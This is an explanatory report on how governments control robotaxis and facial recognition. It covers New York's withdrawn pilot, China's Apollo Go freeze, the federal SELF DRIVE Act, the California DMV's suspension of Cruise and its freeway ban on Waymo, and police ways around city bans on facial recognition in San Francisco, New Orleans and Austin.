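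Drivers' organisations had opposed Governor Hochul's proposal to expand New York's robotaxi pilot. *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents 28,000 drivers, praised the withdrawal of a "highly unpopular" bill. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, also praised the withdrawal. The guild backs a bill by Assembly Member Karines Reyes and Senator Luis Sepulveda that would ban robotaxis across the state. It is hard to judge how much the drivers' opposition influenced Hochul's decision. Reyes said that she and her colleagues had not yet met to discuss the proposal, and the political strategist Jack O'Donnell was surprised that Hochul had given way so early.

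New York City's own tests ended separately. Waymo had been testing eight cars there, each with a trained specialist on board and no paying passengers. The permit expired on March 31, which took those cars off the streets, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to revive the tests, according to Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*.

The drivers in New York had a much easier task than the council in San Diego. New York does not allow paid driverless rides, so opponents there only needed the law to stay the same, and they never had to show that most New Yorkers agreed with them. California allows the rides with state permits, so opponents there must get the state to change its rules. San Diego's council was unanimous, so the legal default probably explains more of the difference in outcomes than the strength of local feeling does.

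Hochul's retreat also removed a local choice. Her proposal would have let Rochester or Syracuse accept or reject a pilot, and now neither can accept one. State control usually worries people who want fewer robotaxis, but in New York it also blocks cities that might want them.

### Texas and China

In 2017, before most Texans had seen a driverless car, the state passed a law barring cities and other local bodies from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. Austin can collect residents' complaints about the cars and publish the numbers, but it cannot refuse a company entry or cap its fleet. The state did not require a special permit either, so for several years there was very little oversight at any level. In 2025 the legislature required operators of driverless vehicles to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend it.

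China shows how far higher levels of government can reach once they decide to act. On the evening of March 31, 2026, between 80 and 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads in Wuhan. They had lost contact with the company's servers and were programmed to stop where they were in that case. Several cars rear-ended them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

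Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day, and China froze robotaxi authorisations for several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that authorisations had resumed. The freeze also affected companies that had nothing to do with the breakdown. Momenta, for example, received a licence to test in Shenzhen only after the freeze ended, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026). By June, officials had drafted a mandatory national standard requiring a car that loses its connection to handle the situation safely by itself.

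Apollo Go's cars returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August. The city's transport office had promised in April to publish the findings of its investigation. But by the time the cars returned, Baidu had still not disclosed exactly what went wrong or how it had fixed the problem, the Chinese trade publication FintecDaily reported in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Chinese regulators had the power to stop the cars, and used it more widely than an American city could. Wuhan's residents seem to have had no part in the halt or the return, and they had little information to judge whether the cars were now safe.

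### The bills in Congress

Congress could remove the decision from American states as well as cities. The main proposal is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released as a draft in January. It would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Three of its provisions matter most here:

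- States and cities could no longer prohibit the deployment of autonomous passenger vehicles, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* explains.
- Manufacturers would have to produce a safety case, much as California already requires.
- Companies could build cars without steering wheels or other manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

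An industry group that represents Waymo pushed for the bill, and unions opposed it. A House subcommittee advanced it on February 10, voting 12 to 11 along party lines, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Dingell voted against this version and withdrew her sponsorship but still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported.

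The SELF DRIVE Act has gone no further. A House committee left it out of the BUILD America 250 Act, the large transport bill its supporters might have attached it to. The Eno Center thought Congress was unlikely to pass rules for driverless passenger cars this session, partly because neither party had settled its position on jobs or pre-emption. The session ends in early January 2027, and the bill will lapse then unless Congress passes it first.

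Driverless trucks are closer to federal pre-emption. The BUILD America 250 Act would let the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration override state laws on driverless trucks that are stricter than its own rules. The bill passed its committee by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to the Office of Congressman Vince Fong (2026), who wrote the trucking provisions. In November, campaigners were petitioning Democrats to abandon the bill (Wilson, 2026).

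The Trump administration wants pre-emption for more than trucks. In July the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme with "preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws", according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). Federal regulators have meanwhile used their existing powers over vehicle design. In June they stopped requiring foot brakes in autonomous vehicles, and in July they allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 of its unconventional cars a year for two years. Neither step overrides state permit rules, because only Congress could do that.

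A federal law can help cities instead of weakening them. After the traffic jams of July 4, San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief supported a federal bill by Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, that would set up a process for ordering driverless cars out of an emergency area. Cars would have to leave within two minutes and stay away for up to 72 hours. Companies would also have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds, and could face civil penalties if they broke the rules. San Francisco, which had lost its argument before California's commission in 2023, was now seeking help from the federal government.

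### Should the decision be local?

The best argument for higher-level rules is that the vehicle itself needs a single standard. A ride across Los Angeles can pass through several of the county's 88 cities, and no company could build a car to 88 different braking standards. Few city halls employ engineers who could assess a safety case. Latta presented his bill as a way to fill gaps in passenger and public safety, according to Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. These are good reasons to have one standard for sensors and brakes, but much weaker reasons to have one rule on how many cars may operate downtown, where they may stop or whether they must leave during a parade. The DMV already limits where each company's cars can drive, so the companies can follow rules that vary from place to place.

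Supporters of state and federal rules also point to people whom a local ban would leave without a ride. Kevin Schwab, of a business group in upstate New York, argued that Waymo could fill gaps in places too spread out for good public transport. At a hearing in Washington, D.C. in July 2026, disabled witnesses described rideshare drivers who refuse passengers with guide dogs. Other disabled witnesses were less enthusiastic because they feared driverless services would be just as inaccessible unless the law required otherwise. A city council may overlook the interests of both groups, especially those of people who live outside the city and only travel into it.

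Some opposition to robotaxis also comes from incumbents with money at stake. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, argues that people who profit from crashes are the biggest obstacle to safer vehicles. Drivers' groups had an obvious stake in New York, and drivers' jobs were the main argument in Minneapolis. A small, organised group can often win in a city council against a much larger number of people who would each benefit a little. But robotaxi companies are organised too, and a person's financial interest doesn't make their complaint false. In July the federal road safety agency told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, as San Francisco's fire department had been saying since 2023.

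San Francisco's later change of mind may be the strongest evidence against local control. If the city had held a veto in 2023, it might well have used it, and residents might never have had the service that 67% of voters wanted to allow two years later. But the commission approved two companies that August and the DMV suspended one of them within three months, so the city's caution was partly justified. The slower expansion that San Francisco's agencies had asked for could have let residents try the cars and still have the chance to refuse them.

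Opponents of pre-emption reply that it removes the most local way for the people affected to give or refuse consent. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that some pending bills would eliminate state and local laws that have long protected road users (Brooks, 2026). A statewide election is a poor substitute for local control. San Diego has about 1.4 million of California's 39 million people, so even unanimous opposition there would represent less than 4% of the state's population. Most other Californians will never wait behind a stalled robotaxi in San Diego and have little reason to vote on the subject.

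Washington, D.C. shows what a city might do if it could decide for itself. It has no state above it, and its law still requires a driver in every car. Charles Allen, a council member, has proposed permits for commercial driverless services, with a cap on the number of vehicles and a tax on each mile they drive. The money would be split between a fund for workers and public transport. Robotaxi companies testified in favour of the bill in July but objected to the cap and the tax. The bill had not passed by August, but the companies had to argue over its terms with a council that still had the power to refuse them.

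## Sudden suspensions: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

California's cities could not keep robotaxis off their streets, but the state DMV could stop a company's whole service in one morning, as it did to Cruise in October 2023. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways but let the company keep running on city streets.

### How a permit becomes a stop

A company needs a permit from the California DMV to run driverless cars in the state, so the department can take them off the road without first winning a court case. It can suspend or revoke a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, and a suspension has no set length, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

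The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave Cruise five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have had to hold within 21 days, but a request would not have lifted the suspension in the meantime. Police could impound any car that kept running. To get its permit back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. Any delay therefore hurt the company, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate.

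### What Cruise told the regulators

The DMV had already intervened once that summer. Within days of the state commission's vote to let Cruise expand, Cruise's cars stalled at intersections, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke the permit. Instead, it got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

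At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the next lane, and the driver fled. A Cruise car in that lane braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath.

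The fullest account of what came next is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state commission. Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), hired the firm, whose lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. The report is still often unflattering to the company.

A Cruise engineer posted news of the dragging on an internal channel at 3:45 a.m. on October 3. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed the DMV at 11:30, but nobody mentioned it at the briefing. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered showing the whole video over a poor internet connection, and a forensic search of the presenter's computer could not establish which account was right.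 The law firm Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably tried to show the full video, and found no proof that anyone meant to mislead the DMV. But some employees had heard second-hand that a colleague was relieved the officials hadn't noticed the dragging.

That afternoon Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, this time without technical trouble. They saw the car move again, asked for several replays and questioned Cruise about it. The city therefore understood the accident within a day but had no power to suspend Cruise. The DMV did, but it learned of the dragging only later, from another government agency. It obtained the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

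### The injury and the missing information

The DMV gave two main reasons for suspending Cruise's commercial permit. It said the cars were not safe for the public, because one had tried to pull over with a person underneath it, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by leaving that maneuver out of the briefing. The department also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing under two similar clauses, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

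The initial collision alone probably did not cause the suspension. The DMV knew on October 3 that a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian, and it let the service continue for three more weeks. A human driver had caused the accident, and few drivers, human or automated, could have avoided someone thrown in front of them.

The dragging was more serious because it revealed a fault that every Cruise car might share. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its driving systems to fix it. The DMV could have suspended the permit for that fault alone, even if Cruise had described everything on the first morning.

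Still, the missing information seems to have mattered a lot. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted, a long time to wait if danger alone was the reason for an immediate stop. During those days, officials told Cruise that it had misled them. On October 23, a political consultant relayed word from the governor's office that the DMV was angry about the video and might revoke the permit. This evidence is third-hand, but it fits the DMV's conditions for reinstatement, under which Cruise had to explain the incomplete disclosure as well as the car's behaviour.

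If Cruise had been open from the start, the DMV might have accepted a pause and a software fix, as it had accepted the smaller fleet in August. Or the DMV might have suspended Cruise sooner, since it would have known about the fault ten days earlier. The order does not show which reason for the suspension mattered more.

### The end of Cruise

Within days of the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every city. In December 2023 it cut 24% of its jobs. The financial penalties came later and were small:

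- The state commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully, according to Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*.
- Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted giving NHTSA a false report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise met their conditions.

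These fines total about $2.1 million. Cruise had made operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, so the fines equaled about 0.02% of its losses.

The DMV's suspension was a temporary measure, but it became permanent because GM gave up on the robotaxi service before Cruise got its driverless permits back. On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the service, citing the time and money needed to expand it and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". GM didn't mention the suspension, but Cruise had by then spent more than 13 months without a driverless service in California while Waymo grew quickly. Cruise was losing so much money that it might have closed anyway, but the suspension had made its competitive position much worse.

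### The blackout and the 2026 rules

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars began stopping at dark intersections and in traffic lanes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 cars stalled. The California State Assembly reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, but the number of cars may be lower because one car could have stopped several times.

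Waymo staff or others had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company remove the cars.

City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March. The company apologised and said a surge of requests from the cars had overwhelmed its remote staff. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had for each car, or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

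The DMV finished new rules in April 2026 after a process that had begun in August 2024, so the blackout did not prompt them. But it is a good test of what they can do:

| Problem | Rule adopted in 2026 | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers could not reach Waymo quickly | Companies must answer an emergency line within 30 seconds, from July 1, 2026 | A quick answer does not move a stalled car |
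| Cars got in the way of emergency crews | Local emergency officials can declare a no-go zone. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes and keep others out | A car that cannot handle a dark intersection may be unable to leave |
| Waymo would not disclose how long cars blocked traffic | Companies must report how many minutes each immobilised car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether others stopped at the same time | The required details do not include the number of remote workers per car |
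| The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit | The DMV can also cut the fleet, operating area, road types or hours, or require a person in the car | The DMV must still decide to use these powers |

Before the new reporting rules, the DMV learned about stalled cars through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. State rules also did not require companies with commercial permits to send it crash reports, although they did so anyway. These companies must now report crashes, system failures, immobilised cars and total miles. Companies must report hard braking only for cars under a testing permit.

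The new police notices for traffic violations are weaker than they sound. The company must forward each one to the DMV, and the police do not have to send a copy. The rules set no fine or other fixed penalty. A human driver who runs a red light is fined and may eventually lose their licence, but a company that receives 50 notices for the same violation might face a restriction or no penalty.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

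Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars were involved in 13 incidents at freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped using freeways in May, told regulators, and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a vehicle has a safety defect, and the remedy here was a software update. Waymo began returning to freeways on July 29, starting in Phoenix, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Engadget, 2026).

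The update did not solve the problem. NHTSA's records list at least eight more cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo changed the software again on November 6, but a few days later three of its cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this incident to November 5, which would put it before the second fix.

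Another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Video of an officer swerving in front of the car spread widely online.

On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing. The Burlingame incident had involved no collision or injuries.

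Waymo then also stopped freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other cities where it offered them, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its cars in those cities ran much the same software, so a fault that California considered dangerous would have been hard to defend in Arizona.

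On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the freeway problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

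To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision. In the meantime Waymo can test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

### Does Waymo's crash record make the restriction unreasonable?

Waymo often answers criticism by citing its crash statistics. According to Potter, the company claims that its cars, when operating with no driver, have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human-driven vehicles would have had over the same distance. It also claims 95% fewer serious crashes.

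These differences are large, and Waymo's cars had driven themselves about 170 million miles by June 2026, according to Curry, so this is good evidence that they injure fewer people than human drivers do. It calls for some caution because Waymo has an interest in the result and the human figure is an estimate, partly because people don't report every minor crash. The companies' crash reports to NHTSA can't replace this comparison. By June 2026 they included 218 injury crashes and two deaths since 2021 across all companies, but those totals don't show the rate per mile or who was at fault.

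More importantly, the 82% figure doesn't measure what the DMV was asking about. It is an average over all roads, and Waymo had offered the public freeway rides for only about six months when it paused them in May. A car could be much safer than a human driver on city streets and still be dangerous around freeway roadworks. Blocking an ambulance or driving through a coned-off lane without hitting anyone also doesn't count as a crash.

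Crash rates are even less useful for a smaller company. In October 2023, a Cruise car injured a pedestrian for the first time in more than five million miles. With only one such event, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000. The DMV could not have learned from so wide a range whether Cruise's cars were better or worse than human drivers. But it could see that a car had driven off with someone underneath it, and that other Cruise cars might do the same.

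### Public distrust or a safety trigger?

Cruise's suspension partly resembles the sudden ban that Abiri's "regulatory whiplash" would predict. San Francisco had formally opposed the expansion, about half of its voters were against the service, and the public had no notice of the suspension. KQED reported at the time that the suspension followed growing public pushback as well as several crashes.

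Most of the evidence, though, suggests that safety concerns would have led to Cruise's suspension even without public opposition. Waymo is the best comparison, since San Francisco's objections applied to both companies. On the day of the suspension, the city attorney called on the state commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Waymo kept its permits, although a regulator that wanted to satisfy an angry public would have had good reason to stop both companies.

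The DMV had also acted against Pony.ai, a small operator in California that attracted far less attention. In October 2021 one of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The DMV quickly revoked the company's permit, even though NHTSA's later recall covered only three vehicles.

The blackout supports the same conclusion, because it caused widespread anger but no suspension. This evidence is weaker, since the DMV didn't yet have its graded powers and may have thought a full suspension excessive.

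Safety concerns explain the Waymo restriction even better. It followed a voluntary pause, a recall and at least one failed fix, and it covered only the kind of road where the fault had appeared. The DMV announced the restriction six days after imposing it, so it probably wasn't trying to appease the public. By then, more San Franciscans viewed self-driving cars favourably than unfavourably, so general distrust in the city is a poor explanation.

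Officials still have to judge what counts as an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard", and a viral video or a call from the governor's office could influence them without being mentioned in an order. The public can also supply the evidence, as the driver who filmed the Waymo car on Interstate 280 did.

Distrust probably did contribute indirectly to Cruise's suspension, through the company's behaviour. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and did not mention the Nissan. Executives wrote to each other that night that they were "under siege" and "drowning", and Quinn Emanuel found that they became fixated on proving that a human driver had hit the woman first. They had a fair point about the Nissan, but focusing on it helped them leave out the dragging, and that omission gave the DMV its second reason to suspend Cruise.

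## Facial recognition bans in American cities, and how they were reversed or bypassed

California's DMV could stop Cruise and Waymo because both companies needed its permits to operate. American police forces usually need no permit to use facial recognition, so city councils that objected to it passed bans instead. A council then has to find out whether its police are obeying the ban, and the police hold most of the records.

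### San Francisco's ban and its exceptions

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the country's first ban on facial recognition in May 2019. It applied to all 53 city departments, but businesses and residents could keep using the technology, and the police could still use footage from private cameras, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. The city's code forbids departments to use facial recognition software or information obtained from it. It makes exceptions for federally regulated facilities at the airport and port, and for a match that a department receives without asking, provided the department lists it in its annual surveillance report.

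Police in cities with bans can receive facial recognition results from other agencies, and it is not always clear whether they asked for them. In 2020 San Francisco police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the picture through face-matching software and sent back a name, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). The center's director said the city's ban did not apply to it. The police said several officers had already recognised the man.

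Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, believed that police often sent out such flyers in the hope that another agency would run the search. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory", as MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post.

MacMillan found that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. The department conceded that these requests broke the law, but the city did not penalize it. The supervisors did learn of the requests, because the department had to report them each year. If those reports are complete, the ban kept use of facial recognition very low. In March 2024 the city's voters made it easier for police to adopt other surveillance technology, but the facial recognition ban is still in the city code.

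### New Orleans: the ban and its reversal

In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, reported that New Orleans police had been using facial recognition despite years of official denials. The department had no software of its own. Detectives emailed photographs to the Louisiana State Police's fusion center, an office where police agencies share information, and asked its staff to run the searches. The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails* describes nearly 50 pages of these requests. The police superintendent at the time, Shaun Ferguson, said he had not known his department had access to the technology.

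The New Orleans City Council banned facial recognition in December 2020 by six votes to one, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* (2020). An earlier draft would have required approval procedures and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system, but the council removed those requirements, leaving itself no good way to detect violations of the ban. The ordinance also let the city use face-matching evidence that no city official had requested or known about.

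Killings then rose to numbers last seen in the mid-2000s. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use facial recognition to investigate 39 listed crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022). Mayor LaToya Cantrell, whose administration had pushed for the change, called the software a "force multiplying tool" (City of New Orleans, *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance*, 2022). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana replied that there was no evidence it would reduce violence.

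Two weeks later the council added conditions. The draft required a judge to approve each search, but the council dropped that requirement after the criminal court's judges objected that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that police had to give the council quarterly figures on their requests and could not use the software to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. Every search still had to go through the state fusion center, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The rules also barred police from using facial recognition as a general "surveillance tool".

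The public arguably consented to this reversal, since an elected council debated it in public, voted and set limits. But the council had approved only searches for particular suspects, and within a few months some officers were using a much more powerful tool.

### Live alerts from a private network

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the non-profit Project NOLA in 2009. It has access to about 5,000 cameras, mostly on private property, which property owners agree to host. In early 2023 Lagarde began adding cameras with live facial recognition, using an $87,000 bequest from a local woman. The network eventually had more than 200 of these cameras.

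The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) reports that Lagarde controlled the watchlist and that an app sent alerts to officers' phones with the name and location of anyone who seemed to match it. The city had no contract with Project NOLA and paid it nothing.

The council could not have learned this from its quarterly reports, which included none of these cases. Most of the detailed arrest records the Post obtained did not mention facial recognition either. In one such case, a detective looking for a man who had snatched a phone sent pictures to Lagarde, who helped identify him and put him on the watchlist. A few days later, the cameras spotted the man in the French Quarter and alerted the police, who arrested him. The police wrote in their report that Lagarde had helped identify the suspect, but they left out both the face matching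 and the live alert.

The Post began requesting records in February 2025. Anne Kirkpatrick, by then head of the department, paused the alerts in early April. She said a captain had flagged them as a possible problem during a review. The public learned of the system when the Post published its investigation in May.

The pause applied only to the automatic alerts Project NOLA sent to city officers' phones. Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed on the locations of wanted people by phone, text and email, which Lagarde calls "unsolicited" tips. State police and federal agencies also kept receiving alerts, which Kirkpatrick called a "double standard", according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*.

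### The argument over the alerts

Supporters of the alerts have a practical case. Police records showed that searches through the fusion center had contributed to only one arrest since October 2022, and investigators complained that the process was slow. Project NOLA claims its facial recognition cameras helped lead to at least 34 arrests. The Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value* reports that when ten men escaped from a New Orleans jail in May 2025, the network identified two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the alarm, and police soon caught both.

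Nobody can verify the figure of 34, which comes from Project NOLA's Facebook posts, and a police sergeant told the Post that Lagarde sometimes overstates the technology's role. There is no count of false matches, or of arrests that police would have made anyway. The jailbreak is better evidence, because speed matters a great deal in catching escapees. But it is a stronger argument for live searches for a few known fugitives than for a permanent watchlist compiled by one private citizen.

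Jason Williams, the district attorney, argues that a tip from Lagarde is no different from a call by a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. As a councilman, Williams had led the campaign for the 2020 ban. His comparison works for unprompted tips, but police often asked Lagarde for help, as they did in the phone case. Neighbours also can't recognise thousands of strangers or search a month of recordings for one face.

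Civil liberties groups fear both mistakes and accurate tracking. The Post counted at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Defendants cannot challenge a match they never hear about. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, said that using a private group removed the safeguards that apply to police evidence. An error-free system would make the tracking problem worse, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the arrangement a "shell game" that could get around the constitutional limits on continuous tracking by police.

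In NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), Lagarde answers that his network is more accountable than a government system because the owners who host the cameras can unplug them. But the owners are consenting on behalf of everyone who walks past, and most people on Bourbon Street seemed unaware that the cameras could identify them. Kirkpatrick would prefer a city-run system with a ban on identifying protesters. That would at least put an elected council in charge. If the alerts are as useful as Lagarde says, the council has a reason to legalise them, but their usefulness does not excuse the officers who used them without waiting for it to do so.

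### Did the pause hold?

An ordinance introduced after the disclosure would have authorised live facial recognition through Project NOLA (Agaro, 2025, *Project Dystopia*). The council postponed its vote in September 2025, and the proposal had stalled by December, so the 2022 rules still applied.

Evidence on whether police obeyed the bans is mixed. Project NOLA said that police requests for its video fell by nearly 80% after May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*. Requests reportedly fell because supervisors had warned officers that they could be disciplined for using the system. If so, the publicity changed officers' behaviour even though the council did nothing.

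Police emails suggest that some officers kept sending photographs to Lagarde so that his system could locate suspects. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, reports that they were still doing so in November 2025. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained thousands of pages of records and shared his findings with the ACLU. He says the department never ordered officers to stop, which is hard to reconcile with the reported warnings. The department dismissed his complaints on the grounds that sending the photographs was not a "use" of facial recognition.

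The emails are better evidence of photo searches than of renewed live alerts. When Lagarde told a detective on November 5 that he had "reactivated your account", he may have meant ordinary camera viewing rather than the live alerts. Project NOLA had cut off the department's remote access to its cameras in September, after police gave footage of a homicide to a television company. It restored ordinary viewing after Lagarde and Kirkpatrick met on November 4, but left the live alerts off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. Photo searches through Lagarde would still seem to break the 2022 rules, because they bypass the state's examiners.

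Wollenweber has received no records from after November, so Stanley's claim that the use continued into 2026 is an inference. New Orleans fits the hypothesis of weakened oversight well. The council kept its legal power over police use of the technology but lacked the information to exercise that power, and it still made no decision after reporters supplied some of the information.

### Three ways round a ban

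Police in other cities have obtained matches without owning facial recognition software. They can get matches from a private operator, another government agency or a neighbouring force.

| Route | Documented case | Did local rules forbid it? | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private operator | Project NOLA sent live alerts to New Orleans officers | Apparently, because searches had to go through state examiners | Reporters requested police records |
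| Another agency | A regional intelligence center named a San Francisco suspect | Disputed, because the code excuses matches that police did not request | A newspaper reported on the criminal case |
| Neighbouring force | Police in Leander, Texas, ran photographs for Austin officers | Yes, except in emergencies that the city manager approved | A reporter obtained emails and other documents |

Some bans permit these routes outright. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get facial recognition results from outside. Pittsburgh's law does not cover technology that another government body runs. Ricky Burgess, a council member, voted for it but told his colleagues it was "simply for window dressing".

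Austin tried to close the gap by also forbidding city employees to use information from facial recognition. Some officers got around this with help from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, who subscribed to Clearview AI, a search service with billions of images from social media. MacMillan found at least 13 cases in which Leander police sent results to Austin police. In at least six of them, Austin police had explicitly asked for a search. One detective wrote that the robbery unit had referred him to a Leander officer for help, so more than one or two people knew about the workaround. Austin's police department said it had never authorised the searches and would review them.

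Better drafting can close Pittsburgh's loophole, but Austin also needed a way to detect and penalise violations. A city could require officers to log every outside request for an identification and let an independent auditor check the log against their emails. Private operators are harder to control. Portland, Oregon, went further than most cities in 2020 by also banning facial recognition in businesses open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city over that measure.

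### Federal agents in cities with bans

Local bans do not bind the federal government. Since 2025, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app searches for a match in a government system. If it finds none, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search again.

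The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* cites a department document saying that ICE does not let people decline and that the government keeps the images for 15 years, even when they match nobody. The Guardian's *How ICE is using facial recognition in Minnesota* reported that officials had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to a lawsuit that Illinois and Chicago filed against the department that month.

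Portland, Maine, bans its own police from using facial recognition, yet federal immigration officials have scanned people's faces there, according to NBC News' *How ICE agents are using facial recognition technology*. The scans did not break the ban, but residents who wanted to walk around without having their faces matched still lost that protection.

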